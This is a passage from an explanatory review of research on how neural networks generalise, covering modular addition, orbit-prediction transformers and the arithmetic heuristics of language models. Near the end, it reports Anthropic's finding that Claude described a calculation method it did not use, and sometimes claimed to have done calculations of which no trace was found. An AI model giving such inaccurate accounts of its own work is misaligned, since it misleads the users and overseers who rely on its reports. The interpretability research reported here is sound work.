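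In a different task, smaller initial weights led to a simpler and more general solution. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to apply two operations in a row. The symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 meant "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8". Training covered 15 of the 16 ordered pairs, but the researchers deliberately mislabelled the pair 3, 4 as subtracting 6 instead of 10. They then tested the missing pair, 4, 3. With small initial weights, the networks correctly subtracted 10. With larger ones, they subtracted 6, as if the order of the symbols made no difference. The correct solution is simpler because it needs only four operations, while treating each unordered pair separately needs ten. With still larger weights, the networks memorised single examples and did poorly even on pairs they had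 trained on.

Networks that look equally good at the end of training can still differ because of their random starting conditions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained to count were nearly perfect at familiar lengths but varied in how well they handled longer sequences.

Initial weights don't always decide the outcome alone. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each network further to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On combinations of cities from both groups, the networks' best accuracies ranged from 7%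 to 50%. The researchers also paired the initial weights of some networks with the data orders of others. A network's original result didn't predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights.

### Clock and Pizza

Architecture can also influence which algorithm a network learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this with addition mod 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They use the name *Clock* for the trigonometric algorithm, which places two numbers on a circle and adds their angles. The alternative, *Pizza*, also places the numbers on a circle but uses the point halfway between them.

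On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 11 + 7 all give 6. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line through 3 and 9, so the direction of the line identifies the answer. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The scores for a candidate answer c show the same weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

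Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in Pizza is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, so all the candidates get nearly the same score. Networks use several circles with different spacings, which compensates for this. One Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle and all of them with six.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which ordinary attention can do. Pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily calculate. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, and those with mostly fixed, equal attention weights tended to learn Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn Clock. Architecture didn't completely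 determine the result, since after several attempts the researchers also obtained Pizza in a very wide network with ordinary attention. Many other networks didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They compared hundreds of networks and found that both attention designs produced almost the same internal arrangement, a flat disc like the one formed by the midpoints in Pizza. The disc appeared even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had already argued that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract method. If this is right, the attention setting changes the details of the algorithm a network learns,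 not which algorithm it learns.

This case can't show that a simpler algorithm is more general. The Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues compared all got 100% of the held-out sums right, and the addition table has no larger inputs on which one of the algorithms might fail.

### Fewer layers or a shorter program

The number of layers a network uses doesn't reliably predict how general its solution is, since using the second layer helps in sorting and hurts in finding the minimum. Program length may be a better predictor. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) measures it in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line needs at most one transformer layer. The paper conjectures that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. If so, a network should handle longer inputs when a program that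 works on them is shorter than any shortcut that fits the training data.

Sorting can be written as a one-line program, and the researchers' transformers sorted lists of 50 numbers well when the longest lists in training had at least 35. Ordinary addition has no simple program, and their networks failed on it when the inputs were only slightly longer than in training. Writing the answer's digits in reverse order and adding markers to match up the digits made a shorter program possible, and most networks then generalised once the training examples were long enough. The researchers used the conjecture to choose these changes, so the improvement is good evidence for it.

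The one-line sorting program finds the next number exactly, however small the gap. A single-stage network only approximates it, so the network's failure on longer lists doesn't show that the simple algorithm is the cause. Another experiment by Gatmiry and colleagues supports this interpretation. In one set of runs with two attention heads per layer, all the networks were single-stage, yet all could sort longer lists. Even one-layer networks could do so if they had two heads, so general sorting doesn't require a second layer.

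It is also unclear which solution has the shorter description length. A single head that must separate every pair of neighbouring numbers may need more precise weights than two layers that share the work, and more precise weights take more bits to describe. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from trained transformers and often finds short, readable ones in small networks that handle longer inputs. Its method might be used to compare programs from single-stage and two-stage networks, which would test simplicity more directly than counting layers. It is not yet known whether larger models trained on natural data split into such distinct groups.

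## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and could predict planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

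The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets and one star of between half and five times the sun's mass. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. Each training sequence listed the positions of all the bodies at fixed intervals of either a week or six months, and a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet doesn't move.

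So the network had a general solution for predicting orbits of this kind. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether that solution would also help with other tasks that depend on the same physics.

### The inductive bias probe

Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task. It requires a postulated *world model*, made up of a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. For an orbit, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When the set of states is finite, the probe works as follows.

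1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of inputs with these labels. Inputs with the same state always get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on this dataset.
3. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and compare the answers across repetitions. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

A held-out input has no single correct answer, because the dataset may not include its state. The probe therefore checks only whether pairs of inputs get the same answer:

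$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right]$$

Here m̂<sub>D</sub> is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) is the state of input x. R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states.

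Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the counter's final position. Four rounds of fine-tuning might give these answers:

| Moves | Final position | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two lists end at the same position but get different answers in round 3, so R-IB is 0.75 instead of 1. The third list ends at a different position, but its answers match the other two lists' answers in five of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. Random labels for two positions agree half the time, so a perfect network's D-IB would average 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but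 the worst possible D-IB.

Orbital states are continuous, so the researchers used numerical outputs that were linear functions of the state. They measured how similar the network's answers for two orbits were and compared this with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. The network was not generalising from the Newtonian state, since it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

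### Forces that follow no law

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output gravitational forces. Newton's law gives the strength of the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. For the eight planets of our solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the positions. The network's predictions at the other positions were poor. They had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the network didn't need to know any masses.

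The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of systems, which they called galaxies. Each sample gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>), and three of the five did not involve distance. When they applied the same method to the predictions of an oracle with access to the true state, they got Newton's law every time.

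Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, built from *heuristics*, partial rules that fail outside some range of inputs. The formulas found by symbolic regression show that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network has several laws of its own. All five samples were random draws from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If its errors follow no simple pattern, symbolic regression can easily find a different bad formula for each sample.

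The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair, because the oracle is given each planet's mass. The network cannot work out the mass from positions, since it hardly affects the orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including the force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. The formula for its predictions was m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

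In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's path and ten values of the force, and had to estimate the remaining values. Their estimates were mostly poor. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, and they are now well behind the best models.

### Lattices and Othello

The researchers applied the probe to two simpler worlds. One was what they call a lattice, a line of two to five positions like the one in the example above. The other was the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and in both worlds more than 99% of the networks' top choices were legal.

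The probe's results were much less impressive. These are the scores for the transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. "Untrained" means fine-tuning started from random weights.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
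| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The lattice scores here are for five positions. The networks did well with two or three positions, and their scores fell as the number grew. In Othello, learning to predict moves barely changed the transformer's R-IB but lowered its D-IB, so the network became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

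The transformer was especially likely to do this with boards that allow the same legal moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network had been trained only to predict the next move, and it had mainly learned the parts of the board that determine that move.

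A disc that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them a few moves later, so training also puts some pressure on the network to learn the rest of the board. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated the sources of this pressure in an Othello transformer. The error in predicting the next move strengthened the representation of squares that affect the legal moves, but had no clear effect on the others. The network learned those other squares for two reasons. Later predictions draw on information from earlier positions in the sequence, so their errors also shape what the network computes at those positions. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a feature needed at one move tends to appear at others. The network ended up representing the whole board, but less accurately for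 the squares that didn't matter immediately.

It is less clear how much the probe's scores matter in practice. Vafa and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that networks with better scores do better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding which colour has more discs. They combine the two measures as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and among the networks trained on moves, a simple recurrent network had the highest value but did worst on all three new tasks. The transformer trained on moves had a lower combined score than the untrained one, but it identified the majority colour 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a good deal about the board that the probe did not detect.

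### Seven thousand unrelated places

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token with its own embedding. The embeddings start random, so at first the network treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. It has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together.

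The network learned positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that the direction in the published network's embeddings that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Errors in position also produce errors in distance, and the network needs distances to apply an inverse-square law.

To find out what makes a good spatial map, they trained small transformers on points moving back and forth along a line. The quality of the map followed

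$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. The left side is the map's shortfall from perfection. Doubling the data divides the shortfall by about 2.2, while doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. With 10,000 tokens and 128 bins, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.008. With 1,024 bins it gives 0.13, and bringing that back down to 0.009 takes ten times the data.

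Finer bins need more data because the network has to learn the location of each one, and each appears only D/V times on average. If only this average mattered, the exponents for D and V would be equal. The exponent for V is larger, so the data must grow faster than the number of bins to keep the map equally good.

The formula can't explain the original result on its own. It predicts a shortfall of about one in ten million for the 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, but the measured shortfall was 0.14. Liu and colleagues did find that improvement slowed markedly in larger runs. In those runs, reducing the number of bins still helped a great deal, but larger embeddings did not.

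### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Using the coordinates directly as numbers removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a network predicting many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with errors. With a suitable amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

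These networks' internal representations depended on the *context length*, the number of past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values could reproduce the force, or the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse.

| Context length | R² for ellipse | R² for force | Error in long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |
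| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. Two positions can be enough because Newton's law determines the acceleration, and the next position follows approximately from the last two:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, where M is the star's mass and Δt is the time between positions. The planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would next reach (1.020, 0.199), but gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions needs this correction, so computing the force would help it predict the next position. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to all of them, which reduces the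 effect of noise in any one position.

The short context works partly because Liu and colleagues simplified the problem. They simulated one planet at a time and gave every star the same pull. In the original data the stars' masses varied, so a network would need at least three positions of the same planet to work out how strongly its star pulls.

### General for which tasks?

Fitting an ellipse works for every closed orbit around a single star, including orbits absent from training. It is therefore a fully general solution for predicting such orbits, but a specialised one if the tasks also include predicting forces.

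The ellipse does contain most of what is needed to calculate the force. If a is half the ellipse's long axis and T is the time for one orbit, the planet's acceleration at distance r is

$$\frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{T^2 r^2}$$

and multiplying by the planet's mass gives the force. But a network that represents ellipses would have to learn this extra calculation from a few examples, while one that already represents forces could simply output them. An ellipse would also be the wrong shape if a second star passed nearby. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this.

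Vafa makes a similar distinction in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). He points out that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of understanding. Under that definition, understanding always concerns a particular property of a system and requires a model good enough for the purpose at hand, so a network could understand where planets go without understanding the forces on them. Neither solution is better for everything, since the network with the short context was worse at predicting positions far ahead.

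### Rebuttal or explanation

Liu and colleagues mostly explain the original finding. They agree that Vafa and colleagues' network did not learn Newton's law, and they got a different result by changing the inputs, training and context length. This rebuts the idea that ordinary transformers cannot learn to represent forces. But they did not fine-tune their networks to output forces or repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their short-context network would pass the original tests.

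Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a rebuttal in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, where they argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. In their replication, they left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its internal values. On orbits with unfamiliar parameters, the readout's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The same kind of readout from the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's computation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning weakened the network's information about speed and distance but not about mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass.

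This is good evidence that the network contained approximate information about forces, even with 7,000 bins and a long context, though the readout's estimates were off by about 25% on average. The objection to narrow data applies mainly to the test on our solar system, because the other force test and the probe used many different stars. Vafa and colleagues were also asking what a network does when it adapts to a new task, and information that disappears during fine-tuning is of little use for that.

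Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated the fine-tuning on forces, again with 7,000 bins and a long context, but changed the original training in two ways. The network predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and it also learned to predict how its internal representation of a body would change between time steps. Neither change used information about forces. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces was 0.337 with the original training and 0.544 with the changes, where 1 would be perfect. A cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of 57 degrees, although the true force always points at the star. The modified network did better on 13 of 16 test orbits. This supports the view that the form of the inputs and the training objective affect how well a network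 adapts to predicting forces, but the comparison used only one training run of each network.

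## Arithmetic in large language models: many partial rules

Partial rules can produce correct answers nearly every time if enough of them apply to each problem. Vafa and colleagues inferred these heuristics from the orbit network's wrong predictions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such heuristics in single neurons of language models doing arithmetic.

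The models tested were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which date from 2021 to 2024 and are far weaker than current models. They had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. The numbers went up to 300, and Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it had to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers. Llama3-8B got about 95% of the problems right, while GPT-J got 37%.

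### Isolating the circuit

*Activation patching* tests which parts of a network affect its answer. The researchers ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved each component's output. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with the saved version. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered for the calculation.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then compute the answer there. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication required 20.

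To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with its average output over many prompts. They measured the circuit's *faithfulness* as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. M is the full model, c is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. If NL were 1 for the full model, 0.97 for the circuit and 0.2 with everything averaged, faithfulness would be (0.97 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.96. The measured average over the four operations was also 0.96. This score doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the problems right, because a correct answer with 97% of the highest logit is still not the top-ranked answer.

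Only a small fraction of the neurons in the feed-forward layers matter. Keeping the 200 most influential in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons for each operation.

### How weak votes add up to 158

Each neuron has a fixed output, which it adds to the network's internal state in proportion to how active it is. For some neurons, this directly raises the logits of certain numbers slightly. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons provide information that later ones can use. Neuron 360 in layer 16 is active when the second number ends in 8, as 68 does, but doesn't directly raise the logit of 158.

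The table shows how such votes can single out an answer. The range comes from neuron 12439, and the other rules are examples of the kinds the researchers found. Giving each rule an equal vote is a simplification.

| Rule for the result | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder 0 when divided by 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
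| Middle digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

No rule identifies 158 alone, but it is the only number that satisfies all four.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if a rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most. This is a demanding test for a narrow rule such as "the second number ends in 8", which would cover about 10% of prompts by chance, but a much weaker one for "the first number is even", which would cover about 50%. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, so the 91% is less informative than the experiments that removed neurons.

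Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the covered problems because other heuristics also supported the right answer, and because some of the removed neurons had been inactive on problems that their rule should have covered. In another test, researchers used each problem's numbers and answer to predict which heuristics it needed. Removing neurons for those heuristics lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated ones. This is good evidence that the model uses the heuristics.

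In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so its mistakes don't seem to come from missing rules. The neurons did raise the correct answer's logit slightly less on those problems, but the difference was small and probably explains only some of the errors.

### No earlier algorithm

To see how the heuristics develop, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero throughout, so there was no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method.

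Pythia kept adding to and refining the same kind of solution, unlike the small networks that switched from memorisation to a rule in modular addition. But Pythia is poorly suited to studying how arithmetic skill develops, because even at the end of training it solved only 43% of the problems overall and 4% of the subtractions. A more accurate model could develop differently.

### Circles and helices

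In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found something closer to a single algorithm. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260 and found that its internal state contained *Fourier features*, quantities that rise and fall regularly as a number increases. A feature that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, one that repeats every 2 distinguishes odd from even, and one with a very long period indicates the number's approximate size.

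The model needed both long-period and short-period features. Removing the long-period features from the feed-forward layers cut accuracy from 99.7% to 36%. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing the short-period features from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They described each number a by a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of four periods:

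$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\mathsf T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

C is a matrix fitted to the model's internal state. To test the description, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum whose first number was not a, then replaced the internal state for that number with the helix for a. This raised the logit of the answer for a by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real internal state for a and 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms.

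Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, much as small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, on the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the sum is at 342°, the position of 95. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

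Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92, while another works out its last digit. The second path uses something like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

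When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it.

### Two levels of description

The accounts mostly describe the model at different levels. The helix account describes how the model represents numbers, while the heuristics account describes when single neurons are active. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle can appear to follow a rule about digits. For example, suppose a neuron's input is the cosine of the angle between a number and 8 on a circle of period 10. The input is 1 for numbers ending in 8, 0.81 for those ending in 7 or 9, and lower for the rest. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it follows the rule "ends in 8" exactly.

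Some heuristics also require a calculation. A neuron can't respond to results between 150 and 180 unless the network has already roughly subtracted the numbers. The disagreement is therefore about whether one procedure or many separate ones produce all these partial results. The studies also used different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. It got only 23% of the additions right in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, so it may use a more orderly method on small numbers than on large ones.

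*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that help the model add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with one period. This is more orderly than a collection of unrelated rules, but it still divides addition into partial results that the model has to combine.

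The model uses the same process even when another would suit the task better. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than working with a 12-month cycle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. When the model got a month question wrong, the same test still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of those errors came from the conversion. The researchers could change an answer by adjusting the circles alone only if they made them ten times their normal size, which suggests that the model also uses other information.

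*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found a shared set of important neurons for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Many of these neurons directly promote the answer, so copying their activity may simply copy the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the formats share the last stage of the calculation than that they share all of it.

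Together, these studies show that the partial rules generalise across many kinds of question, but each is specialised for certain numbers.

### Why training might stop at partial rules

Partial rules are already much more compact than a memorised table. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, and 3,200 neurons handle most of the additions. A full algorithm would clearly do better on much longer numbers, but a model can add short ones well without it.

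A language model that usually gets sums right also has little to gain from getting better at them. If it gives the right answer a probability of 95%, its loss on that answer is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If one token in 10,000 were the answer to such a sum, perfect arithmetic would lower the average loss by only 0.000005. The small networks in the modular addition experiments trained only on arithmetic, so any improvement in it lowered their average loss by the full amount. These reasons are plausible, but none of these studies tested them by changing how often sums appear in a language model's training text.

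A model's starting weights also affect how well it learns addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random initial weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy without developing Fourier features, and it often missed by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54%. When they gave GPT-2-small number embeddings from a model already trained on text, and left its other initial weights random, it reached 100% in all five runs. Training on ordinary text therefore seems to produce a representation of numbers that makes precise addition easier to learn.

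Arithmetic is also harder when the network has to answer in one pass, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to work out the carries. In 9,999,999 + 1, for example, a carry has to travel from the last digit to the first. Multiplication is harder still because the network has to add several partial products.

Errors in small recent models suggest that they sometimes get part of such a calculation right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For example, 48 × 73 is 3,504, so a wrong answer of 3,524 would be close and still have an even tens digit. This is consistent with the model tracking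 odd and even more reliably than exact digits, but Bolton and colleagues didn't examine its neurons. The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

Writing out the steps changes what the network has to learn. Each step of column addition combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases. A model that handles those cases reliably and keeps track of its position can add numbers of any length, because each written carry becomes part of the input for the next step. Partial rules that cover a small range can then serve as parts of a general procedure. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned arithmetic well with written intermediate steps and a changed question format. Current commercial models often avoid the problem by using a calculator or running code for large calculations.

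Written steps help only if the model uses them. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, its internal state contained the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

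## Evolved and trained networks: when separate parts form

Some problems divide into sub-problems that separate parts of a network could solve on their own. Researchers first used simulated evolution to study whether networks develop such parts. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Unlike ordinary training, it can add and remove connections as well as change their strengths.

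*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes the usual test, the retina task. The network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, each on or off. Each half has 16 possible patterns, eight of which count as objects. The network must answer yes only when both halves contain an object, which is true of 64 of the 256 possible images. One part of the network could check the left half, another the right, and a third could combine the two answers, but evolved networks usually don't divide the work this way.

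The networks are scored on all 256 images during evolution, so there are no unseen images to test them on. A network can be more general here only in the sense that it adapts more easily to a new goal.

### Scoring modularity

The usual measure of modularity is Newman's score, Q:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\frac{l_i}{L}-\left(\frac{d_i}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

K is the number of modules, L the number of connections in the network and l<sub>i</sub> the number inside module i. d<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the number of connections at each node in module i. The first term is the share of connections inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the connections were random.

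For example, six nodes can form two triangles joined by one connection. This network has seven connections, including three inside each triangle, and each d<sub>i</sub> is 7, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. With three connections between the triangles, Q falls to 2 × (3/9 − 1/4), or 0.17. Treating all six nodes as one module always gives a Q of zero. Researchers generally look for the division that gives the highest Q.

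### Goals that change

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon found that modules appear when the goal keeps changing but its sub-problems stay the same. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with logic circuits. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between "(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)" and "(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

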